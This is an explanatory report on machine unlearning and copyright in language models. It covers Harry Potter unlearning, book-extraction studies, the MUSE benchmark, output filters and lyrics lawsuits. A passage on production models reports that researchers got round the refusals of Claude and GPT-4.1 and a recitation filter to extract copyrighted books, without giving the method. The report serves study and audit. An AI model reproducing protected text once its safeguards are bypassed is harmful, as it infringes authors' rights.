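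The scores here are the raw numbers (logits) that a language model gives to every possible next fragment of text. The fragment with the highest score is the most likely continuation. With $v$ standing for the list of scores, the formula is

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha \max(0,\; v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

where the baseline is the original model and Eldan and Russinovich set $\alpha$ to 5. One of their example sentences is "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw". With made-up scores, the calculation goes like this:

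| Next word | Original model | Reinforced model | Rise | Generic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 12 | 14 | 2 | 12 − 5 × 2 = 2 |
| Hermione | 11 | 13 | 2 | 11 − 5 × 2 = 1 |
| his | 9 | 8.5 | none | 9 |
| the | 8 | 8 | none | 8 |

The winner is "his", which could begin "his teacher" in any school story.

The formula goes wrong if the extra training changes the order of the names. For example, if the reinforced model has learned to continue this sentence with Hermione, Hermione's score might rise from 11 to 14 while Ron's falls from 12 to 11.5. The formula then lowers Hermione's score to 11 − 15 = −4 but leaves Ron's at 12, so Ron becomes the "generic" prediction. The formula also does little when the original model already gives a name such a high score that further training barely raises it.

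Eldan and Russinovich dealt with these cases by replacing the names. They had GPT-4 go through passages from the books and list expressions peculiar to them, each with an ordinary substitute. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Ron" became "Tom". The dictionary had about 1,500 entries. They then substituted these terms into the text and recorded the original model's predictions for the altered version. The model predicts "magic" after "Harry Potter studies", but something like "art" when the name is that of an unknown boy. In the final procedure, the predictions for the altered text replace $v_{\text{baseline}}$ in the formula.

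But a model trained on such predictions could learn to write "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Jon'". To prevent that, they left repeated names out of the training and lowered the scores of substitutes whose originals had already appeared in the passage.

The last step was to fine-tune the original model on the real text of the books, with the generic prediction as the target at each position. Given a passage about Hermione and Ron, the model learns to continue as if they were any two people. In one training passage, the target after "They directed their" is "gaze" instead of "wands".

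Eldan and Russinovich needed roughly 150 training steps for the unlearning. They report the compute as about one GPU-hour in one place and half an hour on four GPUs in another, both a tiny fraction of the 184,000 GPU-hours used to train the original model. They measured forgetting with a "familiarity" score based on 300 prompts drawn from the books. GPT-4 graded each completion, giving a full point for names or details unique to Harry Potter and a fifth of a point for general wizardry. The average fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Scores on seven general benchmarks changed little, and the largest drop was from 0.440 to 0.414. The new model's completions described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director" and listed a talking cat and a dragon as his best friends.

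Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks themselves. For example, the model still supplied "Mudblood" as the wizarding insult for people with non-magical parents. They published the model and invited others to find more.

### What the model still knew

In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) tried ten prompts on a home computer, and two of the replies named Harry Potter. One of them explained that "muggle" comes from "the Harry Potter book series by Terry Pratchett". This small, informal test was enough to refute the claim that the model could no longer recall anything related to the books.

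*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examined the same model much more thoroughly. Some of the results favour the model. Its familiarity score was 77% below the original model's, a large drop, though smaller than the 98% implied by Eldan and Russinovich's figures. The difference persisted with prompts in Spanish and Russian, although the original model also did poorly in those languages. Unlearning also lowered the score more than instructing the original model to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter did.

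Lynch and colleagues got a different result when they replaced the familiarity score with trivia questions. The unlearned model did nearly as well as the original at choosing between two answers, and slightly better than the original at writing short answers. This is probably because the familiarity score is higher when a model brings up names from the books, a habit that the fine-tuning trained away, while choosing between A and B doesn't require producing those names. They also trained simple classifiers to read the correct answer from the model's internal activations. These worked as well on the unlearned model as on the original for the easier questions, and only a little worse for the harder ones.

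These tests lack a reference model, just as the stress test on TOFU did. The wrong options in the easy questions were not very plausible, so a model that had never seen the books might also have picked many correct answers. The relearning test has the same weakness. Further training on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the books, brought the model's familiarity close to the original's, but nobody trained a model without any knowledge of Harry Potter on the same sentences to see how much it would learn.

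In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) compared the probabilities that the model gives to right and wrong answers about the books. Unlearning had made the right answers less likely, but they remained clearly more likely than the wrong ones. Using prompts optimised to force a cooperative reply without hinting at the answer, they got 57% of the right answers out of the original model and 50% out of the unlearned one, so unlearning had hidden about one in eight of the answers that this attack could otherwise extract.

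*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that the model still reveals details from the Harry Potter books. It correctly gives the rules of Quidditch and names one of the balls, the Quaffle, but places the game in Pratchett's *Discworld* novels. The method removed Rowling's connection to the game while leaving the details she invented, which is the opposite of what a method meant to deal with copyright should do.

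### Expression and ideas

Copyright protects an author's expression but leaves the underlying facts and ideas free to use. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) notes that the US statute excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". A court comparing two works first filters out these unprotected elements and then looks for similarity in what remains. The more original expression a work contains, the "thicker" its protection. A news report that mostly conveys facts has "thin" protection, so copying it word for word infringes but retelling the same facts does not.

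Anyone may write about an orphan who discovers that he is a wizard and goes to a school for magic, but publishing Rowling's chapters requires permission. The details of an invented world fall between these cases, since they are facts only within the fiction. In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), a US appeals court held that a quiz book about the sitcom *Seinfeld* infringed copyright because its questions tested events that the show's writers had made up. A large collection of Harry Potter trivia could therefore infringe too. But a chatbot that names Harry's two best friends has hardly copied the books, and telling a user who wrote the novels doesn't infringe copyright, because authorship is a fact about the real world.

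Eldan and Russinovich's method doesn't follow this line. It removes wands, which are common in stories about wizards and belong to nobody. It also affects subjects Rowling has no claim to. Lynch and colleagues measured the model's familiarity with five related topics and found a drop in four, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. Eldan and Russinovich had foreseen that the model might also forget the Wikipedia article about the books, and suggested training it on such material again.

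A model retrained from scratch without the seven novels would still have read Wikipedia, so it would know that Hogwarts is a fictional school and that Harry Potter isn't a British actor. Judged as record deletion, some of the reported "leaks" are therefore correct behaviour, and the answers showcased as successes are errors. The method makes sense only as concept removal, with the whole fictional world as the concept. Its forget set fits this reading, since about a third of it consisted of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopaedia-style entries about the books. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) went further and used textbook chapters about Harry Potter, written by a language model, as the forget set, and these worked better than excerpts from the novels.

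Developers can build the reference model for this case, at least on a small scale. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained on web text and the seven books, with a component for the books that the developer can switch off, and a second model of the same size trained on the web text alone. With the component on, the first model continued the opening line of the first novel with garbled prose about Hogwarts, Dudley and Madame Maxime. It had learned the books' vocabulary, but the continuation bore no resemblance to Rowling's next sentence. This output would clearly fail a test that measures forgetting by familiarity with the books, yet it seems to give little basis for a copyright objection.

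The opposite error, a low familiarity score for copied text, is more worrying for a publisher. If a model retold one of Rowling's scenes line by line, with "Tom" for "Ron" and "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts", it would score at most a fifth of a point for familiarity. Changing the names in a copied text doesn't make it lawful. The training method could encourage this kind of copying, since its targets come from the original model's predictions for the books with the names changed. Whether that happened is unknown, because neither Eldan and Russinovich nor Lynch and colleagues measured how much of the novels' wording the model could still reproduce. Later benchmarks such as MUSE test this separately.

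### Fan fiction

A test of whether a model has forgotten a fictional world should also cover texts that borrow that world. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this with fan fiction, stories that readers write about an existing author's characters. They avoided Harry Potter because it appears so widely in English training data that it may not represent ordinary copyrighted books. Instead they chose a fantasy novel published after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. They fine-tuned the model on that novel, eleven other novels, and fan fiction for all twelve, then tried to remove the chosen novel with NPO.

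Researchers scored the fan fiction with a standard privacy test, which uses a sentence's least likely words to estimate whether the model trained on it. The further a sentence was from the novel in the model's internal representation, the more likely the test was to classify it as "not unlearned".

Jia and colleagues then automated the idea by having a model write sentences that become more likely after training on the forget set but whose internal representations are far from those of the forget set. They compared the two sets of text across three models, three topics, two unlearning methods and seven measures of forgetting. The two sets' scores differed by more than half a standard deviation in 61.1% of the comparisons. For the novel, they differed by that much in 38 of 42 comparisons, and in all 38 the derived sentences looked less forgotten than the novel.

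This is good evidence that passing a test on the book's own sentences is a poor guide to how a model handles related text. It is weaker evidence that the model kept something it should have lost, because Jia and colleagues deliberately chose difficult sentences and had no model retrained without the novel to show how likely those sentences would otherwise be. A line of fan fiction may score highly just because it is ordinary fantasy prose. Copyright also doesn't settle how badly an unlearned model should do on fan fiction, since a story may borrow a distinctive character in detail or little more than a setting.

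### Imitation without copying

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, try to measure what a text borrows from another without repeating its wording. Their framework, PSALM, starts from the European Union's standard that copyright covers "the author's own intellectual creation". On their reading, this can include plot structure, character development and the narrator's voice as well as the sentences.

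The usual overlap measures can't detect such borrowing. Exact match checks whether the source passage appears unbroken in the output. BLEU counts shared runs of up to four words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. A retelling that rephrases every sentence of a story can keep all its scenes and twists and still score close to zero on all three.

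PSALM instead has a language model compare the two texts on six points: writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, sequence of scenes and world-building. Each comparison is divided into smaller questions, which for narrative voice include who tells the story, how close the narrator is to the characters' thoughts and whether the narrator addresses the reader. The model combines the answers using fixed weights and picks one of five grades from 0 (clearly different) to 1 (nearly identical). It also gives four scores that estimate whether the similarity might be lawful as parody, pastiche or quotation, or because it involves only stock elements of the genre.

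Scharrenberg and Sun fine-tuned a small Llama model on passages by eleven Dutch authors from before 1900, in English and modern Dutch translations, and then used NPO to make it forget some of the works. The scores below are for those works:

| What the score compares | Before fine-tuning (English / Dutch) | After fine-tuning (English / Dutch) | After NPO (both languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.05 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0 for exact match, about 0.15–0.20 for BLEU and ROUGE-L |
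| Style and narrative voice | 0.18 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.97 | about 0.25–0.35 |
| Characters, plot, scenes and world | 0.21 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.95 | about 0.15–0.35 |

NPO removed the exact copies and most of the imitation. Scharrenberg and Sun stress that some outputs still received high grades, especially for characters and world-building, and conclude that unlearning did not return the model to its original state.

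That conclusion is less certain than it sounds. The fine-tuned and unlearned models received the training questions as prompts, which describe a particular scene and name its characters or events, while the original model received only general themes. A more specific prompt would probably have raised the original model's scores too, and the remaining gap in English is already small. The cited equivalence test compares the unlearned model with the fine-tuned one, on works it was supposed to retain, so the test can't show how far the unlearned model is from the original. The scores may also partly reflect the style of the language models that translated the passages, since those models chose much of the vocabulary and sentence structure.

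The legal meaning of the scores is also unsettled. Scharrenberg and Sun validated PSALM on 50 pairs of texts they had constructed, and say this shows that the measurements are stable, not that a court would agree with them. A high score for style would be especially hard to use in court, because a general manner of writing is closer to an idea than to protected expression. High scores for plot, scenes and characters together would be a better reason to have a lawyer read the output.

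## Word-for-word copies of books and news articles

Stopping a model from reproducing a page of a novel is much closer to privacy deletion than removing its knowledge of who Hermione is. The publisher can supply the exact text to be forgotten, and nobody has to decide what counts as part of the fictional world.

### How much models can recite

On average, models reproduce very little of their training data word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained on Books3, could reproduce only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection, but it had memorised a few books almost completely.

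To find them, the researchers gave a model 50 text fragments from a book, about 37 words, and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{50} \Pr(z_t \mid \text{all the text before } z_t)$$

A product of 50 probabilities is usually tiny. Even if the model gave every correct fragment a probability of 90%, it would get all 50 right only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if $p$ was at least 0.1%, then moved ten characters along the book and repeated the calculation. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extractable passage. Meta trained both Llama models below on Books3, and coverage shrinks as the required probability rises:

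| Model | Book | Coverage at $p \ge 1\%$ | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

*Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Results for most of the 200 books were closer to those for *Sandman Slim* than to those for *Harry Potter*. The researchers then generated the whole 304-page *Harry Potter* book from its first few words. The generated text scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

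Companies that keep a model on their own servers can add refusals and filters. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book and kept asking for more, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words in the book's own order. These are the results for the first *Harry Potter* novel:

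| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The settings differed from model to model, so the table is not a ranking. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to get round their safeguards. Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request, although a Google filter against recitation sometimes cut Gemini off until the researchers found a way past it. Most runs on other books in copyright recovered 10% or less, but Claude also produced nearly all of *1984*. Even GPT-4.1's 4% amounts to about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter, after which the model refused to continue.

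A model that refuses to continue a book may still have the rest of it stored in its parameters. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B both before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that the first version readily reproduced text from books while the chatbot hardly did. Fine-tuning the chatbot on Haruki Murakami's novels brought most of the recitation back, including recitation of other authors' books, so the chatbot training had suppressed the copies without removing them.

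Their headline result is less reliable. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three commercial-scale models to expand plot summaries into full passages, gave them summaries of books left out of the fine-tuning, and reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure includes any run of five matching words from any of 100 attempts at each passage, while the usual minimum is about 37 words. A model could write a phrase such as "two cups on the table" without having memorized the book, and a summary that names the characters and events in order supplies many of the words. After fine-tuning on invented stories instead of novels, GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, a result Liu and colleagues had described as almost no extraction.

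Cooper is right about the headline figure, and Liu and colleagues' breakdown by length supports the objection. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 76.6% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Those longer runs cover roughly 3% of a book on average, but this average is also misleading, because runs of 50 words or more from GPT-4o covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Cooper accepts that the long passages, the longest about 460 words, are genuine.

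### The six tests of MUSE

If refusals only suppress a text, unlearning might do better. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE* (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation), tested eight methods on two bodies of text: the Harry Potter novels and a set of BBC news articles. As in TOFU, they added the text by fine-tuning and trained a retraining reference for comparison. The retain set for the novels was a fan encyclopaedia about the series, so the model was supposed to lose Rowling's prose but still be able to discuss her books. The six tests are:

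1. **Exact copying.** The model receives the start of a passage and continues it. The score, from 0 to 100, is the word overlap (ROUGE-L) with the real continuation.
2. **Knowledge.** The model answers questions about the forgotten text, and the same overlap measure compares its answers with the correct ones.
3. **Signs of training.** An attacker tries to tell the forgotten texts from similar texts that the model never saw.
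4. **Utility.** The model answers questions about the retain set.
5. **Size.** The researchers enlarge the forget set and track utility.
6. **Repetition.** They make several deletion requests in a row and track utility again.

The third test uses a number called the AUC. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten text looks less familiar to the model than a randomly chosen unseen one. The benchmark reports how far this number is from the reference's:

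$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{reference}}}$$

For the news articles, the AUC was close to 0 before unlearning, because the articles in the training set nearly always looked more familiar to the model than those outside it. For the reference, it was 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. A negative leakage value means that the method removed too little, and a positive value means that it made the text look suspiciously unfamiliar.

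The results for the novels include several methods from earlier sections:

| Model or method | Exact copying | Knowledge | Leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5% | 66.9 |
| Retraining reference | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0% | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | −25.0% | 0 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | −24.3% | 0 |
| NPO with a penalty for changes on the retain set | 17.0 | 25.0 | −43.5% | 44.6 |
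| Task vectors | 99.7 | 52.4 | −57.5% | 64.7 |
| *Who's Harry Potter* method | 18.0 | 55.7 | 56.5% | 63.6 |

Gradient ascent and plain NPO left the model unusable. With the penalty, NPO came close to the reference on copying and knowledge, but the model lost a third of its utility. Task vectors, which overtrain a copy of the model on the books and subtract the resulting change from the original parameters, achieved almost nothing. No method came within five percentage points of the reference on leakage.

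MUSE counts the zeros in the first two columns as successes, so a model that never answered would pass both tests. But the reference scores 14.3 on copying, because any two pieces of English prose share some words in the same order, and 28.9 on knowledge, partly because the fan encyclopaedia covers the same story. Yoon, Jun and No criticise the benchmark for rewarding low scores on these two tests instead of closeness to the reference.

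In the last row, the *Who's Harry Potter* method cut copying nearly to the reference's level, left most of the knowledge in place and did little damage to utility. It fails the knowledge test, but that matters much less to a publisher worried about copied pages than to someone who wants a medical record forgotten. However, MUSE uses a simplified version that combines two models' predictions as the text is generated. This leaves the original parameters unchanged, so it is suppression. The method also did much worse on the news articles, where utility fell from 55.2 to 28.3.

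On the news articles, NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set cut exact copying to 1.2, but its leakage was 105.8%, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.97. The forgotten articles stood out because they looked so unfamiliar, much as the forgotten postcodes did after gradient ascent. Plain gradient ascent came closest to the reference on leakage, at 5.2%, but its utility was zero.

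The leakage test probably matters least for copyright. It can harm a patient if someone learns that their record was used to train a model for a particular disease, but a novelist who sues a developer usually wants to prove that their book was used.

A low average for exact copying is also weaker evidence than a publisher would need, because it can hide a passage copied in full. If a model scores 14.3 on 99 passages and reproduces the hundredth word for word, its average is 15.2, still better than NPO with the penalty. A copyright audit should report the longest copied passages and how often they appear, as the extraction studies do.

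The last two tests concern whether a developer could run unlearning as a service. Lee and colleagues enlarged the news forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million text fragments, and the model's utility fell as the set grew. Utility also fell when they split the larger set into four successive requests. At a modest 100,000 fragments per book, Books3 would contain about 20 billion fragments, about 6,000 times as many as the largest set they tried.

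### Blocking the copy on its way out

A developer who only wants to stop copies from reaching users has options besides unlearning. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, compared several of them with unlearning, using CNN articles and book chapters. Under their standard, unlike MUSE's, a model should stop reproducing an article but keep the facts in it.

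Instructing the model not to reproduce copyrighted text and filtering out matching text each reduced copying somewhat but did not stop it. Unlearning and adding random noise to the model's choice of words also reduced copying, but both caused a significant loss of factual knowledge from the protected texts. Another approach looks up the protected text and lowers the scores of any words that text makes more likely. It worked well, but it slowed the system down and risked making the answers worse.

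Unlearning also doesn't stop a chatbot from copying text it finds on the web while answering. That text is in the model's input, so the model can copy it without having trained on it. Instructions not to copy and filters that check output for matching text apply both to this kind of copying and to copying from training data.

The filter that Wei and colleagues tested, MemFree, works while the model is writing. Before accepting the next fragment, the program checks whether it would complete a run of a set length that appears in a protected text. If so, the program rejects the fragment and tries the model's next choice. Suppose the limit is six words and the protected text is the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, which is long out of copyright:

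- **Original:** It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a single man in possession of a good fortune, must be in want of a wife.
- **Possible output:** It is a truth universally *known*, that a single man in *receipt* of a good fortune, must *feel* in want of a wife.

The filter has worked correctly, since no run of six words matches, but 20 of the 23 words are still Austen's, in the same places. A shorter limit would break up the copy more thoroughly, but it would also block ordinary phrases that happen to occur in a large collection of books.

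Models produce such near-copies even when no filter pushes them to. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, took a passage of *The Great Gatsby* that an early Llama model continued exactly 14% of the time. Counting two slightly altered versions as well raised the figure to 36%. When they allowed small differences, the share of Wikipedia passages that counted as extractable from the model OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42% to 2.57%. Some passages had no measurable risk of exact copying but a probability above 85% of near-exact copying. A filter that looks only for exact matches would miss these, so a useful filter also has to catch copies with small changes. GitHub's filter for its programming assistant Copilot does this. According to Wei and colleagues, it compares a suggestion and the code around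 it, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub, and hides the suggestion if it finds a match or near match.

Every filter of this kind needs a record of what to block. The operator can store the protected text itself or a fingerprint of each run, which is a short code computed from its words. Fingerprints protect the text less than they seem to, because someone with the list and the program that computes the codes can check any guess. The runs overlap, so a person who knows the first six words of a book can guess the next word, check it against the list, and continue one word at a time to the end.

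Keeping such a record is tolerable for a novel that anyone can buy. US law may also allow it. In 2015 an appeals court held that Google's scanning of books for a searchable database was fair use, and a private copy kept to prevent infringement seems at least as easy to defend. The same design would defeat the purpose of deletion for personal data. To stop a model from revealing deleted insurance numbers, the operator would have to keep a list of the numbers that people had asked it to delete.

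Instead of rejecting individual words, a system could rewrite the passages that match. It would search a finished answer for long matches, have a model rephrase any it found, and check the new version. If a match remained after several attempts, the system would withhold the answer. Because every answer must pass the check before it is sent, this method can guarantee that users never receive an exact match above the chosen length. The model can also recast a whole sentence, which avoids odd phrases like "must feel in want of a wife" that the word-by-word filter produces. But the check only detects exact wording, so a close paraphrase could pass and still infringe.

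Of these controls, only unlearning and training the model to refuse change the model's parameters. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter, so a removal method would be most valuable for open-weight models.

### Other copies of the same text

Record deletion suits recitation better than any other problem covered so far in this report. A publisher can list the forget set, and the reference model's behaviour can be predicted without training it, because a model that wasn't trained on a book won't recite a page of it by luck. For a novel published after the Llama 3.1 models finished training, Cooper and colleagues' 2025 study found no extractable passages apart from a copyright notice and popular quotations. Among about 62,000 other passages, the most likely had roughly a one-in-ten-quadrillion chance of appearing word for word. A long passage that a model reliably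 recites therefore has a memorisation score close to 1, so deleting every copy of it should stop the recitation.

"Every copy" of a book's text is hard to define because books often quote passages that also appear elsewhere. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, yet the model could recite four short parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. These were famous quotations in the book, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. Perfect deletion of Coates's book would, and should, leave the model able to recite them. But if his publisher supplied the whole book as a forget set, a method like gradient ascent would push the model to forget the Bible verses too.

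Toni Morrison's *Beloved* is a harder case because the widely copied lines are her own. The seven largest models in the study all memorised the same two regions of the novel, and both contain lines widely quoted online. Deleting the book file would probably leave those lines intact. Reviewers may be entitled to quote them, and readers may be glad if chatbots can too, so a publisher would gain little from tracking down every quotation.

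Whole pages are less likely to survive in this way. Liu and colleagues searched for their extracted passages in two collections of web text totalling more than eight trillion fragments. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words were in neither collection, while 80 of the 81 test books were in Books3 or LibGen, another pirate library. Long recitations therefore seem to come mostly from complete copies of books, which a developer has a fair chance of finding. But there may be several copies of the same book. The *Harry Potter* text that Cooper and colleagues generated sometimes had "Mom" where the British edition in Books3 has "Mum", which suggests that Llama had also trained on an American edition. A search for exact duplicates of the British file could miss the American one. Popular books are the most likely to be memorised, so publishers most need them deleted, but they are also the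 most likely to exist in many versions, which makes them the hardest to delete.

Sometimes the remaining copy is there lawfully. Suppose a newspaper withdraws its articles from a developer, but a news agency has licensed the same text to that developer for training. The agency's copy belongs in the retain set. A model retrained without the newspaper's files could then recite the articles as well as before and still meet the standard of record deletion. But a licence to train on an article may not cover showing users the whole article. If it doesn't, the developer still needs a filter, even after a perfect deletion. Licensed data can also contain copies that nobody had the right to license. Wei and colleagues give the example of a company that buys access to Reddit posts, some of which may themselves infringe copyright.

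## Song lyrics and the courts

A court that finds a developer liable for copyright infringement has to decide what the developer must do next. If only the outputs infringe, a good filter may be enough. If the model itself counts as a copy of the work, the developer would have to change or delete the model. If the infringement was copying the work for training, nothing the developer does to the model afterwards can undo it. Lawsuits over songs have produced some of the first rulings on these questions, partly because a lyric is short enough for a chatbot to reproduce in full.

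### Two judgments in Munich

GEMA, the German collecting society for musical works, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos durch die Nacht". On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that ChatGPT infringed copyright when it reproduced the lyrics in its answers. It also held that the lyrics memorised in the model were themselves infringing copies, an issue courts had hardly considered before. The court largely granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. OpenAI appealed. The appeal was still pending when the same court decided GEMA's next case on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the music site laut.de.

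That second case was against Suno, an American company whose program turns a short text prompt into a finished song. A summary by Conventus Law lists the six compositions at issue: "Atemlos" again, the refrain of "Mambo No. 5", "Forever Young", "Big in Japan", "Rasputin" and "Daddy Cool". This time GEMA made no claim about the lyrics. Suno had trained its models in the United States on millions of recordings, including these songs, which it took from YouTube by bypassing a download restriction.

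GEMA used the lyrics to find out whether the model had memorised the tunes. It entered a song's words, its title and a style tag, but specified nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. Stressed syllables have to fall on stressed beats, but a composer could still set the same words to entirely different music. When Suno returned the original melody, the court concluded that the melody could only have come from the model. GEMA had entered each prompt between 4 and 176 times. Suno argued that this repetition provoked the result, but the court held that repeating an identical prompt doesn't change the model's probabilities.

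Suno also argued that its model's parameters couldn't hold even 1% of the training data. That may well be true, but GEMA only claimed that the model had stored six very popular songs, and models memorise material that appears often in their training data. Llama 3.1 70B couldn't have stored all of its training data either, and it still reproduced *Harry Potter*.

The court compared the model to a JPEG file, in which information is scattered, and to an MP3 file, which discards sounds people can't hear. The reproduction right doesn't require an exact copy or repeatable playback, so it didn't matter whether the model output the song reliably.

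The court then prohibited four separate acts. Applying its reasoning to a filter and to successful removal gives roughly this:

| What Suno may not do | Would a good output filter solve it? | Would removing the songs from the model solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the songs for training in the US | No | No |
| Keep the memorised songs in a model in Germany | Probably not | Yes |
| Offer the public a model from which the songs can be retrieved | Possibly | Yes |
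| Produce and deliver recognisable versions of the songs | Yes | Yes |

Only the second prohibition clearly requires something a filter can't do. Even there, Suno might have a cheaper option than unlearning. The court found that the model was stored on servers in Germany, so moving it to another country could remove the copy from Germany, although offering it to German users would still be a problem. The judgment doesn't address whether an American court would enforce the first prohibition, a German ban on training in America. The judgment was not final, and Suno could appeal.

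If Suno tried to comply by unlearning, it would have to remove the compositions, which are what GEMA's claim covers. A hit such as "Forever Young" exists in the original recording, live versions and covers by other musicians. Deleting the influence of one recording would be record deletion, and the model could still have learned the tune from the others. The forget set would have to include every version, or the method would have to generalise from a sample, which makes the task closer to concept removal. The concept is still narrow, because it is a particular song and not a whole genre such as 1980s synth-pop.

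Suno would then have to show that the song was gone. Suppose a song comes up once in 176 attempts on average. An auditor who tried the prompt 100 times would miss it with probability $(175/176)^{100}$, or 57%. The auditor would need about 526 attempts with that prompt alone for a 95% chance of seeing the song at least once. The experiments on invented authors and postcodes showed that information can survive unlearning without appearing in ordinary answers. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a song that survived this way would presumably still be a copy, but GEMA would find that much harder to prove.

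The judgment also gives developers in Europe a strong reason to find a reliable way of preventing memorisation before anyone sues. EU law lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them (the text and data mining exception), unless the owner has opted out. The court accepted that this exception can cover the copies needed to train a model, but not works that end up stored in the model's parameters. It added that if current technology can't prevent such storage, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all. Suno couldn't have relied on the exception even if it had prevented memorisation, because it got round YouTube's restriction, which made its access unlawful.

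### Which songs?

Music publishers led by Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023 over its chatbot Claude. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case is undecided. Anthropic agreed to maintain its safeguards against reproducing lyrics, and the parties settled the half of the request that concerned Claude's outputs without a ruling. The publishers still demanded that Anthropic stop using their lyrics to train future models.

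On 25 March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused the publishers' request for an injunction against Anthropic. Li explains the reasons in *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, a law firm's commentary. The order the publishers wanted would have been hard to obey and enforce. It would have covered all the lyrics they owned or controlled, a collection that kept growing, but they didn't say how many songs that was or give Anthropic a definite way to find out which lyrics were included.

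The publishers also failed to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money couldn't later repair. Their evidence of reputational damage mostly concerned Claude's outputs, an issue the parties had already dealt with. They said training had reduced the licence fees they earned from lyric websites, but the judge found too little support for this and noted that such sites don't compete with Claude. According to Engadget's *Anthropic might get to use Universal Music Group's lyrics after all*, she also said the publishers were in effect asking her to define a licensing market before anyone had settled whether training needs a licence.

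Li concludes that the obstacle to unlearning as a remedy is a lack of legal clarity, not technical feasibility. The ruling doesn't support the claim about feasibility. The publishers had told the judge that they were not asking Anthropic to retrain or withdraw existing models, so she never had to consider whether anyone could remove a song from Claude. The ruling does show that a court wants a list of the works at issue, and GEMA won after naming six songs. Unlearning methods also need a list, which is difficult to compile for lyrics. TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* reports Anthropic's argument that keeping lyrics out of training data would be complicated because they appear all over the internet.

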